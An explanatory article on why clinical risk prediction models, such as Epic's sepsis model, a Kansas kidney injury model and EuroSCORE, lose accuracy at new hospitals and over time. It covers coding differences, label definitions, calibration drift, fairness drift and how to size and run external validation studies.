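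A hospital can guard against this mistake by first comparing the average predicted risk with the observed rate. If they match, the model has already accounted for the difference. If they don't, the correction may help, but it can also move the predictions in the wrong direction. For example, the model for blocked heart arteries overestimated risk in Innsbruck, but the formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by 1.75 because the disease was more common there than in the training data. The odds needed to be multiplied by about 0.35.

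### Sicker patients and the first Epic model

The first Epic sepsis model's AUROC varied between nine hospitals in one network by far more than differences in the sepsis rate alone could explain. To find out why, researchers examined more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

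Patel and colleagues obtained the sepsis rate and AUROC for each of nine hospitals. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, sepsis rates ranged from 4.0% to 8.2% and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only −0.2 across those seven. The strong correlation therefore depends heavily on the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, which may have been unusual in other ways.

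The explanation is still plausible, because something similar happens between departments of a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* tested which clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis. In the emergency department 95.1% of the variables did, compared with only 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. But a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count are less informative in a unit where most patients have them. Fixed scores became less accurate in the departments where their components were weak predictors, while the accuracy of the machine-learning models fell less.

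### The same drug under a different code

The nine-hospital study could only test whether hospital characteristics were associated with poor results. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined the workings of their own model to see what had gone wrong. They trained boosted trees on data from stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center to predict kidney injury within the next 48 hours, then ran the finished model at five other American health systems.

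For moderate to severe kidney injury, the model's AUROC was 0.81 on later patients in Kansas and between 0.68 and 0.80 at other sites. A simpler regression model did no better at those sites, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.78 in Kansas. The outcome rate can't explain the lower AUROCs, because it does not affect the AUROC and was similar everywhere (1.6% to 3.2% of stays). Refitting the model to local data helped a great deal. At one site, it raised the AUROC for kidney injury of any severity from 0.71 to 0.83, which shows that the local records contained useful information that the Kansas model was not using.

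Much of the drop in performance came from differences in coding. All six systems had converted their records to a common format, but of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data, only 1,933 existed at all six sites. The second most important predictor in the Kansas model was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The other five systems also gave patients vancomycin, but recorded it only under other codes, some more general and some more specific, so the Kansas model processed their patients as if none had received the drug in that form.

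The difference in codes is a measurement shift, and the right remedy is to map the codes to each other. Refitting the model would also work, but it needs thousands of local cases to learn a mapping that a pharmacist could provide. Other differences were harder to fix. For example, mapping codes can't correct for the fact that low hemoglobin went with a higher risk of kidney injury at one site and a lower risk at another.

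Song and colleagues also devised a way for a hospital to estimate in advance how much accuracy a model will lose. It measures how differently the model's most important predictors are distributed at the two sites. For the top 13 predictors, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the drop in AUROC, but there were only five receiving sites, and the researchers chose 13 because it gave the best fit. When they varied the source hospital and the type of model, the correlation was above 0.9 for 16 of 18 models. The method compares only the predictors, however, so it would miss a pure concept shift.

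### Models that recognize the hospital

A model trained on data from several hospitals can still do worse at a new one, because it may have learned to use the source hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one system than at another, so recognizing the source helped predict the diagnosis, but only for X-rays from hospitals in the training data.

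Suppose a developer pools 1,000 patients from a hospital where 30% have the disease with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that detects only which hospital a patient is from gives everyone at the first the same high score and everyone at the second the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.78 on held-back patients from the same pool, but 0.5 within either hospital.

A model can also identify a hospital from health records alone. A vancomycin code that only one hospital uses identifies that hospital, and a laboratory test that only one hospital offers might do the same. The simplest check is to calculate the AUROC for each hospital separately as well as for all of them together.

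### When the label itself differs

The outcome label may also mean different things at the two hospitals if it comes from diagnosis codes. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared two children's hospitals, SickKids in Toronto (59,298 admissions) and Stanford's in California (24,639 admissions). They chose seven conditions that a laboratory result alone can establish, such as a low platelet count, and checked how often each hospital's codes recorded them.

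| Condition | Severe by laboratory result: SickKids | Severe by laboratory result: Stanford | Diagnosis code: SickKids | Diagnosis code: Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 3.9% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Anemia | 4.5% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low neutrophils | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

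The two hospitals are fairly similar when conditions are counted from laboratory results, but low platelets are almost 30 times as common at Stanford when they are counted from diagnosis codes. Severely low neutrophils are more common in Toronto but are coded more often at Stanford. Across all the comparisons, including a group of Stanford adults, an average of only 20% of the cases found in laboratory results also had a diagnosis code, though few codes recorded a condition that the results did not show.

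The codes in Toronto didn't even reliably show which hospital units had more of these conditions. At Stanford, units with more abnormal results also had more of the matching codes, with rank correlations from 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36.

This undermines the prevalence correction, which depends on a reliable outcome rate at each hospital. If a model predicts a 10% risk of kidney injury for a child at Stanford, correcting for Toronto's rate of kidney injury codes would lower the prediction to 0.7%. Correcting for the rate of severe kidney injury measured by laboratory results would lower it only to about 4%. A developer who tested the code-based correction against Toronto's codes might well find it accurate on average, because the test would use the same codes that caused the error.

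### Missing measurements

Toronto also ran significantly fewer laboratory tests per day in the hospital than Stanford, for every test that Guo and colleagues studied. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that such differences can cause. A measurement may be missing for more patients at one hospital than at another, and the kind of patient who lacks it may also differ.

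A missing test result can mean different things at different hospitals. Suppose doctors at one hospital skip the lactate test only when they see no sign of infection, and 1% of untested patients become septic. At another hospital, the laboratory can't run the test at night, so untested patients are much like everyone else, and 4% become septic. A model trained at the first hospital will associate a missing lactate result with low risk. At the second hospital, it will predict only about a quarter of the true risk for patients who arrive at night.

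You et al. tested a partial remedy on models that predict death in intensive care, using data from 106,488 patients in 82 American hospitals. They used conformal prediction, which turns a predicted risk into a list of plausible outcomes (death, survival or both) that should include the true one for a chosen share of patients, here 90%. With a single cutoff for everyone, the list can include the true outcome for 90% of patients overall but for fewer of those who lack a given measurement. You et al. picked the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals and set separate cutoffs for patients with and without it.

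When the test hospitals were pooled, the separate cutoffs brought the worse-served group closer to the 90% target. The average gap fell from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for logistic regression, and from 2.9 to 2.6 for boosted trees. But when each hospital was evaluated on its own, the improvement shrank, and for boosted trees the separate cutoffs did worse than the single one. Part of the reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel out when hospitals are pooled. If the list is right for 95% of such patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%, even though each hospital is 5 points off the target. Any multi-hospital study that reports only an overall result can hide errors in this way.

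### A sepsis model that did travel

Some models work about as well in a new hospital. Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a neural network trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.96. On Duke patients, the model had earlier scored 0.88 in an internal test and 0.94 in a later period.

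The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives enough detail to suggest why. A patient counts as septic when the record shows at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage, all defined by fixed limits that any hospital can apply. The label doesn't depend on billing, and the model uses diagnosis codes only from the previous 12 months, as background on a patient's chronic illnesses. Most of its other inputs are vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, and several of these are also part of the label. A patient who already has a fast pulse, a fever and a high lactate counts as septic once a blood culture is ordered. This overlap makes the prediction easier at any hospital, and some of the correct alerts were probably for patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

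The setting also made the model's task easier. The test included only patients who came through an emergency department, and it covered only the first 36 hours. Most such patients aren't seriously ill and are easy to rank below a septic one. The test didn't include patients with complicated illnesses late in a long stay, who were the hardest for the first Epic model.

The high AUROCs also hide differences that staff would notice. The highest AUROC, 0.96, was at a freestanding department with no hospital attached. If each department set its alert threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76% of septic patients at the main hospital but only 27% at the freestanding department, probably because sepsis is rarer there.

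Duke's developers were among the researchers, and nobody has tested which of these advantages mattered most. The most likely one is the label, because a developer can't expect a model to predict the same outcome at two hospitals unless both define it the same way.

### Do models pretrained on health records travel better?

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, which learns from a very large number of patient records by predicting hidden or upcoming entries. They then adapt it to a particular task, such as predicting kidney injury. Med-BERT, for example, learned from the records of 28 million patients. These models arguably should work better at new hospitals. If the training records list vancomycin under dozens of codes, each followed by the same kidney tests, a model could learn that the codes mean much the same thing, which the Kansas model had no chance to learn.

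In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) describes the behavior of foundation models for health records on unfamiliar groups of patients as "poorly characterised". Zheng cites a review of 84 such models, most of which researchers had evaluated on tasks that reveal little about their value to a health system. According to Zheng, newer benchmarks also show that pretraining helps less when there are few labeled cases or when patient groups behave differently from one another. The finding about labeled cases is surprising, because pretraining is supposed to help most at hospitals with few cases of their own. Zheng argues for a different design, in which the model shows doctors a group of similar past patients and what happened to them, but that design also rests on hypotheses that still need testing.

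Pretraining seems most likely to help with differences in coding, if the training records come from hospitals that code in different ways. Developers still need a new hospital's own records and staff to learn how common sepsis is there, and whether a missing lactate result means that a doctor was reassured or that the laboratory was closed.

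## Why do a model's predicted risks go wrong over time?

The differences that make a model fail at a second hospital also develop over time within a single hospital, as treatments improve, the patient population ages, laboratories introduce new tests and coding rules change. This usually causes calibration drift, in which predicted risks move further from observed frequencies. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every model has an expiration date, which is usually not stated.

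### Better surgery, older patients

EuroSCORE, which dates from the 1990s, estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery. Its predictors include the patient's age, other illnesses, the condition of the heart and the type of operation. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%, an O:E ratio of about 0.73. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8% and the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, a ratio of about 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

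The predicted risks rose because patients were older on average and more of them had had a recent heart attack, and EuroSCORE correctly gave them higher risks. Deaths fell largely because care improved, and the formula has no predictor for that. Together, the two ratios imply that a patient with a given score was about half as likely to die at the end of the period as at the beginning. Better care may also explain part of the change in patients, since the researchers suggest that it made surgeons more willing to operate.

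Among older patients the mismatch was wider still by 2016. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives the average scores and death rates for British patients from 2002 onward, from which the O:E ratios follow:

| | Ages 70–79, first year | Ages 70–79, last year | 80 and over, first year | 80 and over, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 7.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% | 15.0% |
| Died in the hospital | 5.1% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
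| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Drift of this size undermines comparisons between surgeons, which often use the ratio of observed deaths to the number the score predicts (the O:E ratio). Suppose a surgeon did 200 operations in 2011 on patients with an average predicted risk of 7.6%. EuroSCORE predicts about 15 deaths, but the national death rate would give between 5 and 6. If 11 patients died, the surgeon's death rate was about twice the national rate, yet the O:E ratio is 0.72, which looks excellent. The ratio would exceed 1 only if at least 16 patients died.

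Dividing every surgeon's ratio by the national ratio of 0.37 would correct the average, but a surgeon who operates on many frail 80-year-olds would still get more undeserved credit than one who does routine bypasses. This is because the original EuroSCORE overestimated deaths particularly in high-risk patients, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

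EuroSCORE II, which replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012, shows that a model can be wrong for years without drifting. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It overestimated deaths throughout, with quarterly ratios of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95, but the error did not grow substantially. Much of the variation between quarters was probably chance. An average quarter had about 103 deaths, few enough for the ratio to vary randomly by about 20% in either direction.

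### Why the ranking usually survives

A model's ranking of patients by risk tends to stay accurate because many improvements in care lower everyone's risk together. If better anesthesia halves every patient's odds of death, every prediction becomes too high, but the patients stay in the same order. Only the model's intercept needs to change.

The order of patients by risk changes only when some benefit much more than others. If a new heart failure drug cuts one patient's risk from 30% to 8% and does nothing for another patient with a risk of 10%, the old model ranks those two in the wrong order. But most pairs of patients keep the same order, so the AUROC hardly falls.

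Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the intercept and weights of a heart surgery model vary over time. The intercept fell steadily. Some risk factors kept roughly the same weight, but others, including poor function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and surgery on the aorta in the chest, became less dangerous than fixed weights would imply.

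A model can also deteriorate while its AUROC stays steady. Patients are easier to rank when they differ more from one another, so a hospital that starts treating a wider range of people may see no drop in AUROC even though some of the model's weights no longer fit.

### Seven models of kidney injury

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tested whether some kinds of model drift less than others, which can't be learned from the history of heart surgery's one famous score. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, each with a different method, such as logistic regression, random forests or neural networks. They then tested each model on patients from the next nine years.

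All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but they came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, whose predictions remained well calibrated for a larger share of admissions.

The main cause seems to be that kidney injury became less common, with its incidence falling from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. Davis and colleagues found that changes in the rate were strongly linked to the growing overprediction. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% in the last year would have had an O:E ratio of 0.81. The regressions may have overpredicted even more, because the patients had also become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. If these changes raise a model's predictions, its average prediction rises while the actual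 rate falls, as happened with EuroSCORE.

The rate fell equally for all the methods, so it cannot explain why they differed. The differences coincided with changes in how strongly particular predictors were associated with kidney injury. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers models of death within 30 days of admission, Davis (2017) found that changes in the mix of patients did less damage to the random forest, the neural network and a penalized regression than to the other models of death.

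One possible reason is that an ordinary regression multiplies a patient's odds by a fixed amount for each risk factor, even when the combination of factors is rare in the training data. If each of four risk factors doubles the odds, a patient with all four has 16 times the odds of a patient with none, so a 2% risk becomes about 25%. The true risk might be only 15%, but if hardly any patients in 2003 had all four factors, the error would matter little until such patients became common. A random forest averages the outcomes of training patients who resemble the new one, and a penalized regression uses smaller multipliers, so both are less prone to extreme predictions.

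Machine learning models don't always drift less. In the Japanese readmission study that Alabi and colleagues summarize, by contrast, logistic regression stayed better calibrated than the tree-based models when researchers tested them on later patients. The two studies emphasize different errors, since the Japanese result concerns the spread of the predictions and not their average. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a more flexible model will need less attention.

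### When the codes change

Changes in record-keeping can damage a model's ranking of patients by risk more than changes in care can, because they take information away from the model. When American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 69,832 (Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024, *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*).

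Suppose a readmission model uses diabetes codes from the previous 12 months of records, and a code doubles the predicted odds. After the switch, new stays no longer produce the codes the model uses. A woman whose diabetes first appears in the record in November 2015 gets the same prediction as someone without diabetes, so her predicted odds are half what they should be. Patients with earlier stays keep their old codes until those are more than 12 months old, so the error grows for a year and then levels off. Because this error lowers the predictions, it could temporarily hide the overprediction that comes from better care.

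One remedy is to translate the new codes into the old ones, but the official conversion tables don't always give a single match. For example, the ICD-10 code for an unspecified single episode of depression has two possible equivalents in ICD-9. In the records of the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, about 80% of stays had at least one diagnosis code that a program could not translate. Shortening the codes to their first three characters resolved many of these cases. Five codes accounted for 62% of the rest, and a clinician could probably map those five by hand in an afternoon.

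Researchers disagree about how much the switch hurt existing models. Grundmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Yang and colleagues found a drastic loss of performance and blamed it mainly on the new codes and a change in how staff took microbiology samples. Grundmann and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they tested language models that read admission notes. The models were trained on intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012 and tested on newer patients, up to 2019. For one model, the AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.828 for death in the hospital and from 0.721 to 0.697 for length of stay.

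The results suggest that text is more stable than coded data, which makes sense because a doctor who writes "type 2 diabetes" uses the same words under either coding system. But the test was somewhat lenient, because the researchers left out stays with codes they could not translate and did not measure calibration, where drift usually appears first.

A new record system can have the same effect as new codes. If it stores a drug or blood test under a different name, the model treats the item as missing, as the Kansas kidney model did with vancomycin at other hospitals.

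### COVID-19

An epidemic can change a hospital's patients, treatments and records within weeks. In early 2020 many patients arrived with fever and breathing trouble, which are also common in sepsis. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts in the first months of the pandemic, and a hospital temporarily turned it off. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert rate in the same episode as more than doubling. Both figures can be right if the hospitals had fewer patients. With a third fewer, 43% more alerts would mean 2.1 times as many per patient.

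Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, however, found no surge in alerts at two German hospitals, and at one of them the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic than before it.

### Drift that affects some patients more than others

A hospital that tracks only overall calibration may not notice that a model has become worse for one group. Davis and colleagues looked for this "fairness drift" in 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained three random forests on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Calibration and accuracy worsened for all three. The readmission model changed most, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

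The gaps between groups did not follow the overall trend. For readmission, the model got worse overall, but the gap between Black and White patients stayed about the same. For pneumonia, accuracy fell in both groups, but faster for Black patients.

The pneumonia model's calibration held steady for women and worsened for men. This narrowed the calibration gap between the two groups without improving predictions for women. Over the same years, the gap in accuracy widened.

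In the 2013 test, the model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but its detection rate for future pneumonia cases was 18 points lower. Both differences probably arise because pneumonia is rarer in women, so fewer women have a predicted risk above the threshold. That leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cases, so higher accuracy did not mean that the model served women better.

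Recalibrating the models on all patients together didn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. It improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, and so brought back the gap between men and women. It also left the racial gap in that model's accuracy in place. The study was exploratory and tested many trends at once, and the figures for women are imprecise, so any single gap could be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that a model's overall performance is a poor guide to its performance within groups.

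### Drift that made little difference

The German study is the best evidence that drift can be harmless. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues built separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained the models on earlier patients and tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen. None of the AUROCs changed significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen, mostly at higher predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen. Net benefit at the thresholds that mattered to clinicians did not change significantly for any model.

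Staff in Nürtingen might still have noticed more alerts. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The number of flagged patients per septic patient therefore rose from about 7 to about 10. The researchers think this was probably because staff were recording more observations per patient, and the rise began before the pandemic.

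This barely changes net benefit because the alert threshold was so low. A threshold of 2.67% implies that the hospital will accept 36 false alarms to catch one true case. At that ratio, five more false alarms per 100 patients count as much as 1.4 more missed sepsis cases per 1,000 patients. A hospital whose nurses already ignore alerts might give false alarms more weight.

The study may also understate drift, because the researchers excluded some of it in advance. At Bad Oeynhausen they discarded all admissions from before 2017. Staff had recorded much less delirium in those years, before the hospital made a large effort to recognize the condition. A model already in use then would have started to underpredict recorded delirium as recognition improved, even if delirium itself had not become more common.

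The same problem may explain why only kidney injury stayed well calibrated at both hospitals. The researchers defined kidney injury using standard clinical criteria that rely on laboratory values, but took sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which depend on coding policy. They ruled out dataset size and injury rate as explanations, because reducing each in the kidney data did not produce a shift. They did not test the labels themselves, so this remains a plausible hypothesis.

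### How fast does drift happen, and what predicts it?

EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by about 7% a year. In the veterans' kidney study, the injury rate fell by about 2.4% a year. If a model starts out well calibrated and its average prediction stays the same, its predicted risks will be 25% too high after about three years at the EuroSCORE rate, or about nine years at the kidney study's rate. Tests that last only three or four years, like the German one, can easily miss the slower drift.

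Drift also comes in bursts. In the study of veterans' operations, an automatic detector triggered a recalibration whenever overall calibration had clearly worsened. Over ten years, it did so twice for the model of death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. The pneumonia and readmission models each had two recalibrations in 2020 alone. All three models had at least one in 2014, the first year after training, but drift may not have been the cause. The pneumonia model was already overpredicting slightly in its 2013 test, with an O:E ratio of 0.92.

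Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues suggest that retraining a sepsis model every couple of months is probably enough, but that the model may need a complete overhaul if the relationship between the predictors and sepsis changes (*Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, 2023).

The most useful warning sign is a change in how often the outcome occurs, provided the hospital keeps the same definition of the outcome. Changes in the predictors are less informative, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that monitoring them alone is not enough to detect drift. With EuroSCORE, for example, deaths fell among patients with the same score, which monitoring only ages and diagnoses would not reveal. Changes in predictors can also cause false alarms. In the Dutch data, the share of heart operations planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%, but van Dijk and colleagues found no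 substantial change in EuroSCORE II's performance.

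## What does external validation prove, and how is it done well?

External validation means running the finished model on new patients and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. It is needed because the developer's own data can't show how the model will perform with another hospital's drug codes or next year's patients. How much it proves depends on where the new patients come from.

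### Internal validation

Testing a model on the patients used to build it makes it look better than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show this with data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten made-up ones unrelated to survival. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. Models built on small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to almost 1 when tested on those same samples.

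Developers use internal validation to try to remove this optimism. The simplest method is to split the patients at random into a training set and a test set, but Collins and colleagues advise against it. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients in both sets, while in a large dataset the two sets differ only by chance, so the test adds little. A developer can also keep re-splitting the data until the result looks good.

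Cross-validation wastes less data. The developer divides the patients into, say, ten groups, builds a temporary model on nine of them and tests it on the tenth. The developer repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then averages the results and builds the final model on all the patients.

Bootstrapping estimates the optimism directly:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size as the dataset, putting each patient back after drawing. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
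2. Build a model on this sample, repeating every step of the original process, including the choice of predictors.
3. Measure the AUROC of this model on the sample and on the original patients. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and subtract the average optimism from the AUROC that the real model had on its own training patients.

If the real model scored 0.85 and the average optimism is 0.06, the corrected AUROC is 0.79.

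These methods reveal overfitting, because chance patterns differ from one sample to the next, but they miss local coding habits and most leaks, since those are present throughout the dataset.

### External validation

The new patients can come from another period, another place or another type of care, and each choice reveals different problems.

| Type | New patients | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
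|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Same hospital, later | Drift, new codes, new treatments | Reliance on local codes and habits |
| Geographic | Other hospitals | Differences in patients, equipment, coding and outcome rates | Leaks that are the same everywhere, later changes |
| Setting | Another type of care, such as general practice instead of a hospital | Predictors or risk groups that mean something different there | Leaks that are the same everywhere, later changes |

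de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, describe temporal validation as the weakest of these, since the same researchers usually run it with the same methods. Some studies don't even go that far. According to Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, researchers often call a random split of one dataset an external validation, when it is a weak form of internal validation.

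A change of setting can make a model unsafe. The Wells score estimates whether a patient has a blood clot in a deep vein. Its developers built it using data from hospital outpatients, and 3% of those it rated as low risk had a clot. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe a test in general practice, where 12% of the low-risk group had a clot. Family doctors suspected clots in a different group of patients, so they could not safely use a low-risk rating to rule one out.

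### Leaving out one hospital at a time

A developer with data from several hospitals can look for geographic problems before finishing the model. The method is called internal-external cross-validation. With ten hospitals, it works like this:

1. Set aside hospital A and build a model on the other nine.
2. Test that model on hospital A's patients, and record its AUROC, O:E ratio and calibration slope, each with its margin of error.
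3. Put hospital A back, set aside hospital B, and repeat until every hospital has been left out once.
4. Pool the ten results with a random-effects meta-analysis. This estimates the average performance and also how much the true performance varies between hospitals, after allowing for chance.
5. If the results are good enough, build the final model on all ten hospitals.

De Jong and colleagues also use the procedure to choose predictors. They add a predictor only if it improves a score that combines average performance with a penalty for variation between hospitals. This rule would probably exclude a predictor like the Kansas vancomycin code, which worked in only one place. At some hospitals, the resulting model may perform slightly worse than a model built for that hospital alone, and it will often still need a new intercept at each hospital.

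With fewer than ten hospitals, the method gives an unreliable estimate of how much they differ. The hospitals in a shared database may also resemble one another more than they resemble the next hospital to buy the model.

### Why the range matters more than the average

A hospital that is considering a model wants to know how it will perform there, and an average over other hospitals doesn't answer that. A 95% prediction interval does, at least roughly. It gives the range in which the result at a new hospital should fall:

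average ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance between hospitals, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a little over 2 when there are about a dozen hospitals. Testing the model at more hospitals reduces SE but not τ, because τ reflects real differences between hospitals.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues describe another model for blood clots, which researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average it predicted 2% more cases than occurred, which is almost perfect. But the prediction interval showed that in a new population it might predict from 0.38 to 2.72 times the true number of cases. If the error were the same for every patient, a predicted risk of 10% could mean a true risk of 26% or of 4%. The researchers judged the model inadequate.

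The range can also show which errors a developer can fix centrally. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries:

| Measure | Average | Expected range in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

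The whole range for the slope is below 1, so the predictions are likely to be too extreme almost everywhere. The developer could halve the spread of the predictions on the log-odds scale, which would bring most slopes to between about 0.7 and 1.3. The model predicts too many deaths in some places and too few in others, so no single correction can fix the O:E ratio, and each hospital has to correct it with its own data.

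### How many patients does a validation need?

A small validation can make a good model look bad, or a bad model look good. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a model that predicts whether patients admitted with COVID-19 will die or need breathing support or critical care. Each validation had 100 patients, of whom about 43 had the outcome. The model was perfectly calibrated, yet the calibration curves showed observed risks from about 0% to 30% where it predicted a risk below 5%.

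*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends a common rule of thumb, which is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. The researcher decides how wide a confidence interval is acceptable for each performance measure, calculates how many patients each measure needs, and uses the largest number.

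The sample size calculation for the COVID-19 model uses an assumed outcome rate of 43% and an assumed AUROC of 0.77. A confidence interval 0.1 wide for the AUROC requires 347 patients, one 0.22 wide for the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio requires 423, and one 0.3 wide for the calibration slope requires 949. The study therefore needs at least 949 patients, about 408 of them with the outcome.

The figure for the O:E ratio is easy to check by hand. When the ratio is close to 1, its standard error is about √((1 − φ)/O), where O is the number of patients with the outcome and φ is their share of all patients. If 182 of 423 patients have the outcome, φ is 0.43 and the standard error is about √(0.57/182), or 0.056. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is about 0.22 wide.

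Rare outcomes need very large studies. If only 3% of stays involve sepsis, then by the same formula a study would need about 310 septic patients, or roughly 10,300 stays, to reach the same precision.

Riley, Snell and colleagues also simulated how much the calibration curve of the COVID-19 model would vary by chance in studies of different sizes:

| Patients | With the outcome | Spread of observed risks over most of the curve |
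|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

Increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients gains little, and they doubt it would be worth the cost. Most published studies are too small. Debray and colleagues cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 79% of the validation studies had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

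### Can a model ever be validated?

Even a large study at many hospitals measures a model's performance only at those hospitals in those years. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no model is validated once and for all.

A model's AUROC can fall in a new place because the patients there are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. This can happen even if every predicted risk is correct. In one study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from testing the models on more similar patients, who were participants in clinical trials, rather than from faults in the models.

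Measurements also vary between clinicians. In a study of women with ovarian tumors, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted. Better measurement can even make a model's predictions worse. If clinicians recorded only the most obvious users in the training data, the model's weight for hormonal therapy is based on those women and will be wrong for the milder cases that a careful clinician also records.

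The last reason is that patients and measurements change over time, as they did for EuroSCORE and the veterans' kidney models.

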